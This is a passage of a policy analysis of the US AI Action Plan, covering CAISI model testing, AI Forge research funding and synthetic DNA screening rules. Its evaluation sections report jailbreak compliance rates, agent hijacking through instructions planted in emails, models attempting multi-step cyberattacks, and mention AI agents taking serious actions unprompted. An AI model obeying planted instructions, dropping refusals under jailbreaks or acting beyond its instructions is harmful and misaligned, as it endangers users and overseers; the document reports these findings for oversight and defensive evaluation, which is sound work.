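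A related worry is that DARPA hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. In one challenge, on systems that keep learning while in use, it says that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to deal with the security problems. Better control improves safety when the military would have used the system anyway, but if the research leads the military to use AI for decisions it would otherwise have left to people, the effect on safety could go either way.

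At $1.5 million per project, federal money alone probably would not change much. AI Forge may help more by giving researchers access to the companies' models and to computing power on a scale that few university researchers could afford. Researchers cannot properly study how the largest models work by using small ones.

A shrinking federal research budget undermines the program, a problem that Stephenson and colleagues had raised for the plan as a whole. In July, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for research on how to understand or control AI. A university that loses other grants may use an AI Forge award to keep existing researchers employed, in which case the award adds less safety research than its size suggests.

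The White House, whose attention Dean Ball thought decisive, does not seem to regard this research as central either. According to the Wilson Center, when Kratsios testified to Congress in January 2026, he summarized the plan as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

The results could reach the leading developers. Eight of them helped choose the problems, and GovSignals expects projects to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so any company could use it for free. This is close to the open resources that Stephenson and colleagues had requested. The LessWrong post expresses a somewhat different hope, that the program will get alignment research, meaning work on making AI do what people want, into government and military systems. That could happen without changing how companies train the models they sell to everyone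 else.

A company would adopt the results if they were cheap to implement or improved its product. If a control method slowed a model down or delayed its release, the company could ignore it, because companies have no obligation to use the research. Stephenson and colleagues' procurement proposal would have helped by giving developers a financial reason to build systems that outsiders can understand.

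## Model evaluations and government testing by CAISI

The White House gave most of the plan's testing to CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department whose survival had been in doubt until June 2025. Safety groups were about as pleased with this as with the interpretability research. CAISI has since published careful evaluations of Chinese models, but it has no power over American developers. When the government intervened over American models in June 2026, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

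### Three different jobs

The plan groups three tasks under evaluation: improving the science of evaluation, testing frontier models for national-security risks, and examining Chinese models.

The science needs work because it is easy to measure the wrong thing. A model may score well on a set of math problems without being good at mathematical reasoning, for instance because it saw similar problems in training. NIST treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and counts it among the field's open questions. The White House recommended five actions:

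- guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
- research on how to measure AI, led by NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation;
- meetings at least twice a year, hosted by CAISI, where agencies and researchers share what they have learned;
- testbeds, or secure real-world settings for trying out AI in fields such as farming, transportation and health care;
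- work on new metrics by the NIST AI Consortium.

Some of the testing is meant to get AI into use. The White House wants the testbeds to help researchers build new systems and "translate them to the market", which gives some support to Habryka's objection that better tests speed up AI development. The objection seems weaker against tests for dangerous capabilities, since testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent isn't much use for improving a product.

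The plan asks CAISI to test frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with help from agencies that know about the threats involved. The tests cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House also wants agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date. Its main argument is that American models are the most advanced, so foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers.

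The White House asks CAISI to look for security holes, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider take control) in Chinese models, and to compare their capabilities with those of American models. In the plan's section on free speech, it also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". It makes no recommendation to publish the results for American models.

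### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Companies cooperated voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024, and the institute and its British counterpart tested at least one model before its release.

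After Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, the future of the AI Safety Institute was uncertain. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, still inside NIST. His department describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

Seven weeks later the White House published the plan. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of IAPS counted 17 mentions of CAISI and found this "exciting", given how recently its existence had been uncertain. The count overstates CAISI's importance a little, because several of the mentions are only in lists of agencies. But Ee and O'Brien had good reason to be relieved. A testing office depends on a few specialists who could earn far more elsewhere, and on developers who trust it with unreleased models. If the administration had closed CAISI, a later government would have needed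 a long time to rebuild either the staff or the trust.

### What safety groups praised, and what was missing

Bullock's list of the plan's ten highlights starts with tests for national-security risks and also includes CAISI's work on standards and evaluation science. He wrote that both parties should want the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against these risks.

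According to MacKenzie in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation counted the national-security tests among its proposals that the plan adopted. Brad Carson, the group's president, hoped the tests would help people understand "the big risks frontier models create for the public". The Center for AI Safety's general praise for the plan presumably covered testing too.

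Carson also described the plan as more oversight of AI combined with a hands-off approach to firm rules. That is accurate, and the hands-off approach causes most of the problems with the testing provisions. Developers can decline to take part. The White House did not say whether CAISI should test a model before its release or afterwards, when a fix may come too late. It also named no consequence for a bad result. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI cannot issue regulations, although its findings could prompt another agency to do so. The White House hints at this by suggesting that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations to apply existing law.

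Voluntary testing may make developers more open, since the office can't punish them, and it gives them access to weapons experts they could not easily hire. It works well for companies that want to find their models' problems, but it does little about companies that don't, and those are presumably the ones the public should worry about.

Ee and O'Brien also raised concerns about CAISI's lack of a basis in statute and its need for resources. One commerce secretary created the office and another reshaped it, so a third could abolish it without asking Congress. Only Congress could establish CAISI in law, but the White House didn't ask for such a law.

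### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose CAISI discovers that a model an American company plans to release in a week can guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon. CAISI would know this only because the company gave it the model.

CAISI would tell the company first. This would often be enough, because few companies want their chatbot to help a terrorist. The company could strengthen the safeguards, ask CAISI to test them again, and delay the release if necessary. But it might argue that the information is already in textbooks, or notice that a competitor is about to release something similar. If it decided to go ahead with the release, CAISI could not stop it.

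CAISI could warn the White House and the agencies it works with, but the plan contains no instructions for what they should do next. Its incident response provisions don't cover an unreleased model that hasn't caused an incident. Agencies could decline to buy the model, but the only condition the plan places on AI contracts concerns ideological bias. CAISI could go public, but every developer would probably stop trusting it, and criminals could learn which model to use.

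The power to restrict models lies elsewhere in the government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but neither seems to have made much difference. So the government can do more about a dangerous model than the plan suggests, but it has no settled way of using its testers' findings when it acts.

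Releasing open weights leaves even less room to act, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing offices published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, which made it an easier target than a well-run company's network. With four days left before the planned release of the weights, the two offices could only warn people with weak defenses.

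### The published evaluations

CAISI published its first big report under the plan in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

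The gap in security was wider. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models.

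Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". CAISI's staff were more careful, warning that the results were preliminary and that they were not endorsing any system, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

In a smaller evaluation that December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but trailed the leading American models. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with only 7 percent for its answers in English.

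The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, has the most interesting method. CAISI borrowed it from school exams, where a statistician can estimate how good the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results, then converted the abilities to a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. At that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

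CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap would be about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on those. On PortBench, a non-public software test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but the two were nearly level on several public math tests. These results are a good argument for having a government office that writes its own tests.

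Later findings were less favorable to American companies. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that another Chinese model resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the staff tried. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an obviously criminal purpose. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. These mixed findings suggest that CAISI was not only trying to help Lutnick sell American AI.

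These reports also let readers check the White House's claim that American models are a preview of foreign ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks. When CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a newly released American model, the government may therefore have only four to eight months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

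CAISI has also worked on the science of evaluation. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to automated testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with AI's help than without. Uplift is close to what matters in the chemical weapons example, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little to the danger. It is unclear whether CAISI has held the twice-yearly meetings.

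### Agreements, money and leadership

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach without guardrails. Later that month the department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models.

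CAISI had about $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. This gap is strange, since most of the leading AI developers are American.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took over as director. Burns was the kind of leading AI researcher the plan had called for recruiting. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026)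 reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was the acting head.

Two proposals in Congress would make CAISI's position more secure. One is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026. It would write CAISI's current work into law, allow it up to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Supporters wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding that amount. Bullock thought the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it already does, "maybe a little bit better".

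The other proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license the private auditors that frontier developers would have to hire. Developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws were too broad.

### Chinese models and American ones

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while it carried out a new executive order on government access to models before release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials. The letter, which his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praises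 CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

NIST lists CAISI reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all of which came out after the June order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, therefore overstated the pause when it reported, as late as November, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Either the pause was short or it didn't cover Chinese models.

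The public gets no comparable reports on American models. Every model evaluation that NIST lists from CAISI since June 2025 is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. Oscar Delaney of IAPS anticipated this imbalance in July 2025. Delaney thought the plan provided for meaningful oversight of adversaries' AI but little transparency from American developers, whose internal models are ahead of the adversaries' models. CAISI's later figures support the point about capability. On a test of building software exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

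It is harder to show that work on Chinese models has displaced work on American ones. CAISI has to run American models to make its comparisons, and it does other testing in private. Evaluations of Chinese models can also matter for catastrophic risk, because a weaker model whose safeguards anyone can remove may be more dangerous than a stronger one that its developer controls. Tests for Chinese Communist Party talking points have much less to do with that risk, and they use staff time that a small office could spend on other work.

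The developers' published safety documentation is better evidence that American models get too little attention. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The simplest explanation is that CAISI has less money and fewer people than the British institute, though it may be reporting its findings confidentially. Bullock told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what the British institute does, given that "these are our frontier labs".

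By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents take serious actions without being told to.

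CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that the government would leave such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts, and some critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. That closeness might have helped in June, when the testers had little say over Mythos. But the critics probably have the better case, because the White House had removed one director after four days and ordered the pause in publishing.

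## Screening orders of synthetic DNA

The White House recommended that the government require screening of synthetic DNA orders for federally funded research and enforce the requirement, which was almost exactly what biosecurity groups had requested. The policy came out in November 2026, fifteen months late. It is stricter than the rules it replaced, but it won't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't apply to anyone who buys DNA with private money.

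### Why DNA orders are a checkpoint

A chatbot can explain a laboratory method and a biological design tool can propose a new gene, but someone has to turn the design into physical DNA before it can infect anyone. People who need long pieces of DNA usually order them from a company. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that AI now affects nearly every stage of developing a bioweapon, but that researchers still consider synthesis the key point for stopping misuse.

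IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the case at greater length. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wrote it after comparing DNA orders with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They preferred DNA because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, while restrictions on most other supplies would affect only a few pathogens. An order for DNA also reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes. Finally, long, accurate DNA is hard to make, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA.

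Falling prices make screening more urgent. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic material that cost $300,000. The same material would now cost less than $1,000.

Some specialists doubt that DNA orders deserve so much attention. Sentinel's staff acknowledge that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount the older objections that making a working pathogen takes practical skill that is hard to write down, and that there are other ways to get hold of one. AI probably weakens the first objection, since a chatbot may be able to teach some of that skill, but it doesn't affect the second.

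### Checking the order and checking the buyer

In sequence screening, a supplier compares the DNA in an order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. This can show whether someone is ordering part of the smallpox virus or the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein. In customer screening, the supplier checks who is ordering and why. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises suppliers to confirm that the person raises no red flags, belongs to a legitimate institution and has a legitimate need for the material. It also advises them to confirm that the institution legally exists and has some reason to work with DNA.

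Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer because a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine laboratory, may order a dangerous sequence. In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible. A sequence check might have flagged the order, although suppliers did not usually screen such short pieces at the time. A customer check should have revealed that the company did not exist.

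Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. Free software can compare sequences quickly, but a person may have to look up a buyer's publications, employer and any sanctions. According to a study cited by IFP, each customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. Even a small cost matters to a supplier with thin margins, because everyone benefits from preventing an epidemic and the supplier's competitors may not screen. Many responsible suppliers therefore want the government to make screening compulsory.

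### What existed before the plan

In December 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended using research money to enforce screening, as Epstein and colleagues recount. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023, but both versions were voluntary.

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden had ordered in Executive Order 14110, made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the requirement had two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen orders of 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) or more. From 13 October 2026, the threshold would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for short pieces that could combine into something dangerous.

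The weak point was proving that suppliers followed the framework. A guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists six duties, and the first is to state that they follow the framework, on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency. A supplier with a poor screening system could make the same statement as one with a good one.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left the framework's status in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", and gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

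Trump's order kept much of Biden's policy. Biden's officials had wanted suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and Trump's order repeats those words in a passage that EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quoted with strong approval. Trump's order added a demand for enforcement and aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens.

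### The plan's three actions

The White House published the AI Action Plan when OSTP had less than two weeks left to meet that deadline. The section on biosecurity recommends three actions:

- Require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers with robust sequence screening and customer verification, and create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
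- Have OSTP bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data, so that they can spot fraudulent or malicious customers.
- Have CAISI, national-security agencies and research institutions build and maintain tests of AI models for national-security risks, which include biological ones.

The first action mostly repeated Executive Order 14292, so it mainly added emphasis. The plan was weaker than the order on private buyers, because the recommendation covers only institutions that receive federal money. The data-sharing action was the most original of the three.

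In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins center, Melissa Hopkins compared the plan with the center's requests. The center got much of what it asked for, including three of its main recommendations to the White House: the screening requirement, evaluations run jointly with security agencies, and more research on how to measure AI. It had also wanted the government to require CAISI to put biological risks first, but the plan lists them alongside cyberattacks and other weapons. The center had asked for training in both AI and biology, whereas the plan's training provisions are largely about electricians and other workers who build data centers. Hopkins thought agencies could partly make up for this by hiring people who know both fields.

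Over the years, NTI has mainly asked for international action on screening. In 2020 it and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening system that suppliers anywhere could use, and an organization in Geneva now offers free screening software. The White House wrote that working with allies to get screening adopted abroad would be essential once American tools and rules had matured, but none of the three actions covers adoption abroad.

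### What the Johns Hopkins guide proposed

Hopkins devoted the most detailed part of the guide to orders split among suppliers. A buyer can divide a dangerous sequence into pieces and order them from different companies, none of which can see the other orders. Hopkins thought the 2024 framework had not fully dealt with this problem.

Under Hopkins's proposal, NIST would appoint or accredit a third party, inside or outside the government, to run a database. Suppliers would report possible split orders and other suspicious behavior to the third party, which would look for patterns. No supplier could see another's orders, which matters commercially because a drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is developing. Hopkins expected that Congress would have to pay for the database.

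Hopkins generously read the plan's second action as an attempt to solve this problem. The text mentions only screening for bad customers. Agencies could satisfy that with a shared list of suspicious names, without anyone comparing the pieces that different suppliers had sold.

Hopkins wanted CAISI's evaluations to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. CAISI would first choose the outcomes it most wanted to prevent, then identify the abilities an AI model would need to help cause them, and then design tests for those abilities. Hopkins warned against running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm, as the leading AI companies largely do already. This is sensible advice for an office as small as CAISI, though by following it CAISI might miss a model that could help someone poison a few hundred people.

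Hopkins also wanted CAISI to examine specialized models trained on biological data as well as chatbots. A chatbot can enable more people to make a known pathogen, for which vaccines or drugs may exist, while a biological model might help design a new one that spreads more easily, kills more people or evades existing vaccines. This distinction is blurring because chatbots can now operate biological models.

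A rule based only on computing power could overlook these models. The largest when Hopkins wrote, Evo 2, had 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and was smaller than frontier chatbots. But a biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Hopkins therefore suggested that CAISI consider a model's size, its training data, how general it is, and how easily it works with other systems. Very few biological models would qualify for testing, and their developers could decline it, as chatbot developers can.

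Hopkins also warned about parts of the plan unrelated to screening, including the remotely run laboratories that the White House wanted to fund. Hopkins pointed out that they reduce the skill an experiment requires, and wanted rules on verifying samples, checking customers and logging experiments before the government built a national network of these laboratories. The government went ahead with the network before it had a screening policy.

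### The missed deadline

Americans for Responsible Innovation had tried to influence the new framework before it was due. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* of 9 July 2025, the group praised order 14292 as "bold" and warned that DNA synthesis was both an American strength and one of the country's most vulnerable areas (Weathers, 2025). The deadline passed in early August without a framework.

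For more than a year, researchers and suppliers had only an old framework that the government had promised to replace. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official page on the subject, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. Suppliers had good reason to wait before spending money on better screening systems.

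On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies' support is the most impressive, because they would have to do the screening. The AI executives gave up little by endorsing a duty on another industry, though their companies benefit if screening makes a model's mistake less likely to lead to an epidemic.

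Later that month Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for an answer by 17 July.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal money for the life sciences, and anyone they pass the money on to, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers".

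To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified, confirm who its customers are, and report flagged orders to the authorities. It must also keep records for at least eight years, as the 2010 guidance had recommended. That period matches the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of a biological agent. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish a list of qualifying suppliers.

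NIST will write the standards and test both the screening systems and the suppliers, including through mock attacks. It will also maintain the official list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. This addresses a complaint from 2020, when companies and researchers told HHS that suppliers had applied the guidance inconsistently because there was no federal list. This work may also help against sequences designed by AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect.

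An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Because a university could lose so much, it will probably check its laboratories' orders more carefully than any federal inspector could.

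The policy phases in over 340 days. The table compares it with the three documents that came before it.

| | 2024 framework | Order 14292, May 2025 | Action plan, July 2025 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science money | The same, with private research as a further aim | Institutions with federal research money | Recipients of federal life-science money |
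| Proof that a supplier screens | Its own statement | "Verifiable" screening, with enforcement | Enforcement in place of statements | Systems tested by NIST, and an official list of suppliers |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Left to the new framework | Not specified | 50 nucleotides |
| Orders split among suppliers | Checks for combinable pieces planned for the second stage | Left to the new framework | Data sharing about customers | Reports of flagged orders to the government |

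Replacing the old framework therefore caused a delay, since under Biden's timetable the threshold of 50 nucleotides would have applied from October 2026, a year before the new policy takes full effect. However, the new policy doesn't rely on suppliers' own statements that they comply. The change is probably worthwhile if agencies keep to the schedule, but they could have strengthened enforcement without leaving the field unsure of the rules for fifteen months.

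### What biosecurity experts thought

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy a workable system for federally funded science. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, who wrote it, praise the NIST standards, the uniform reporting, the penalties, and the rules on benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. The new policy requires them to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

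Severance and Jordan mainly objected to the policy's scope, because private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but gave them no means to do so. A supplier with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI also noted that a later president could revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on "the availability of funding".

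Three biologists gave similar verdicts to the journal *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported their comments in a Chinese science newspaper. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some key terms vague and thought the threshold of 50 nucleotides was too high. He also expected a lot of extra work for biosafety staff at research institutions, and hoped that suppliers would extend screening to all their customers.

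Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the benchtop rules apply to new machines, while many older ones are already in use, a problem NTI had not emphasized. The White House encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. She also noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or not. In 2010 she supported the voluntary guidance and argued against stricter oversight.

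Sentinel Bio was pleased too, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) called the policy a big step. But the policy conflicts with Sentinel's own strategy in one respect, because HHS will now publish a list of suppliers that screen. Sentinel's staff had warned against such lists in June, since an attacker could also use one to see which suppliers to avoid. The government probably can't avoid publishing a list, because a university can't buy from approved suppliers without knowing who they are. The problem would disappear if every supplier in the country had to screen.

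Monrad and colleagues also conceded that screening may not remain as useful as they had hoped. Many current screening methods already need improvement because of advances in biology and AI. They said they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can easily extend the requirement to private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. It would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers.

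The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as introduced on 31 August 2026 and still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The combined bill would cover all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever their customers are. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years.

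The bills have a better chance of passing than most AI safety legislation because both parties, the AI companies and the larger DNA companies support them. The larger DNA companies' support deserves some suspicion, because they can afford compliance more easily than small suppliers can. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that large companies may shape the rules to protect themselves, and suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services as remedies. The larger obstacle is that Congress passes very few bills of any kind.

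### Who benefits so far

The White House has largely kept its promise on the first action, at least in its written policy. Federally funded biologists will have to use suppliers whose screening the government has tested, and institutions will face penalties if their biologists don't comply. This is one of the few safety recommendations in the plan that have led to a binding rule.

Federally funded biologists are not the main concern, because someone planning an attack would probably not apply for a federal grant. The policy protects the public mainly if suppliers that want federally funded customers also screen everyone else, as some probably will. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, which gives suppliers elsewhere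 a reason to follow American rules.

This will probably not be enough. In a model Sentinel's staff developed with a biosecurity expert, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, because a determined buyer can go elsewhere. The benefits rise quickly only after 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen, and Sentinel is aiming for 80 percent. Only a quarter of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 DNA suppliers of all kinds worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify.

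The other two actions have produced fewer visible results. Under the new policy, suppliers and screening systems report to the government, but neither NTI nor the Congressional Research Service describes a way for suppliers to share data with each other, and Hopkins's database doesn't seem to exist. A screening service that works for several suppliers might notice some split orders, but only among its own clients. CAISI's published reports concentrate on software, cyberattacks and general ability, so outsiders can't tell how much biological testing it does or whether it has examined any specialized biological models.

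None of these measures gives AI developers new duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy puts the burden on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies whose models design the sequences. A related policy on dangerous biological research, which the White House issued in July 2026 under the same executive order, also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country or organization of concern. A company can therefore release a model that designs pathogens without breaking either policy, and the government would rely on a DNA supplier to notice if someone ordered the DNA to make one.

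## Chip exports, model theft and open-weight models

Screening DNA orders helps when dangerous people already have a capable model, while other parts of the plan affect who can get one. Safety groups use the term "proliferation" for the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to people or governments who would misuse them. The plan proposed tighter control of AI chips and better protection against theft, which could limit proliferation, but it also promoted exports of American AI and encouraged open-weight models, which could increase it. The administration has since let China buy much better chips than it could in July 2025, but has made it harder for Chinese companies to get them through other countries.

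### Chips, theft and location checks

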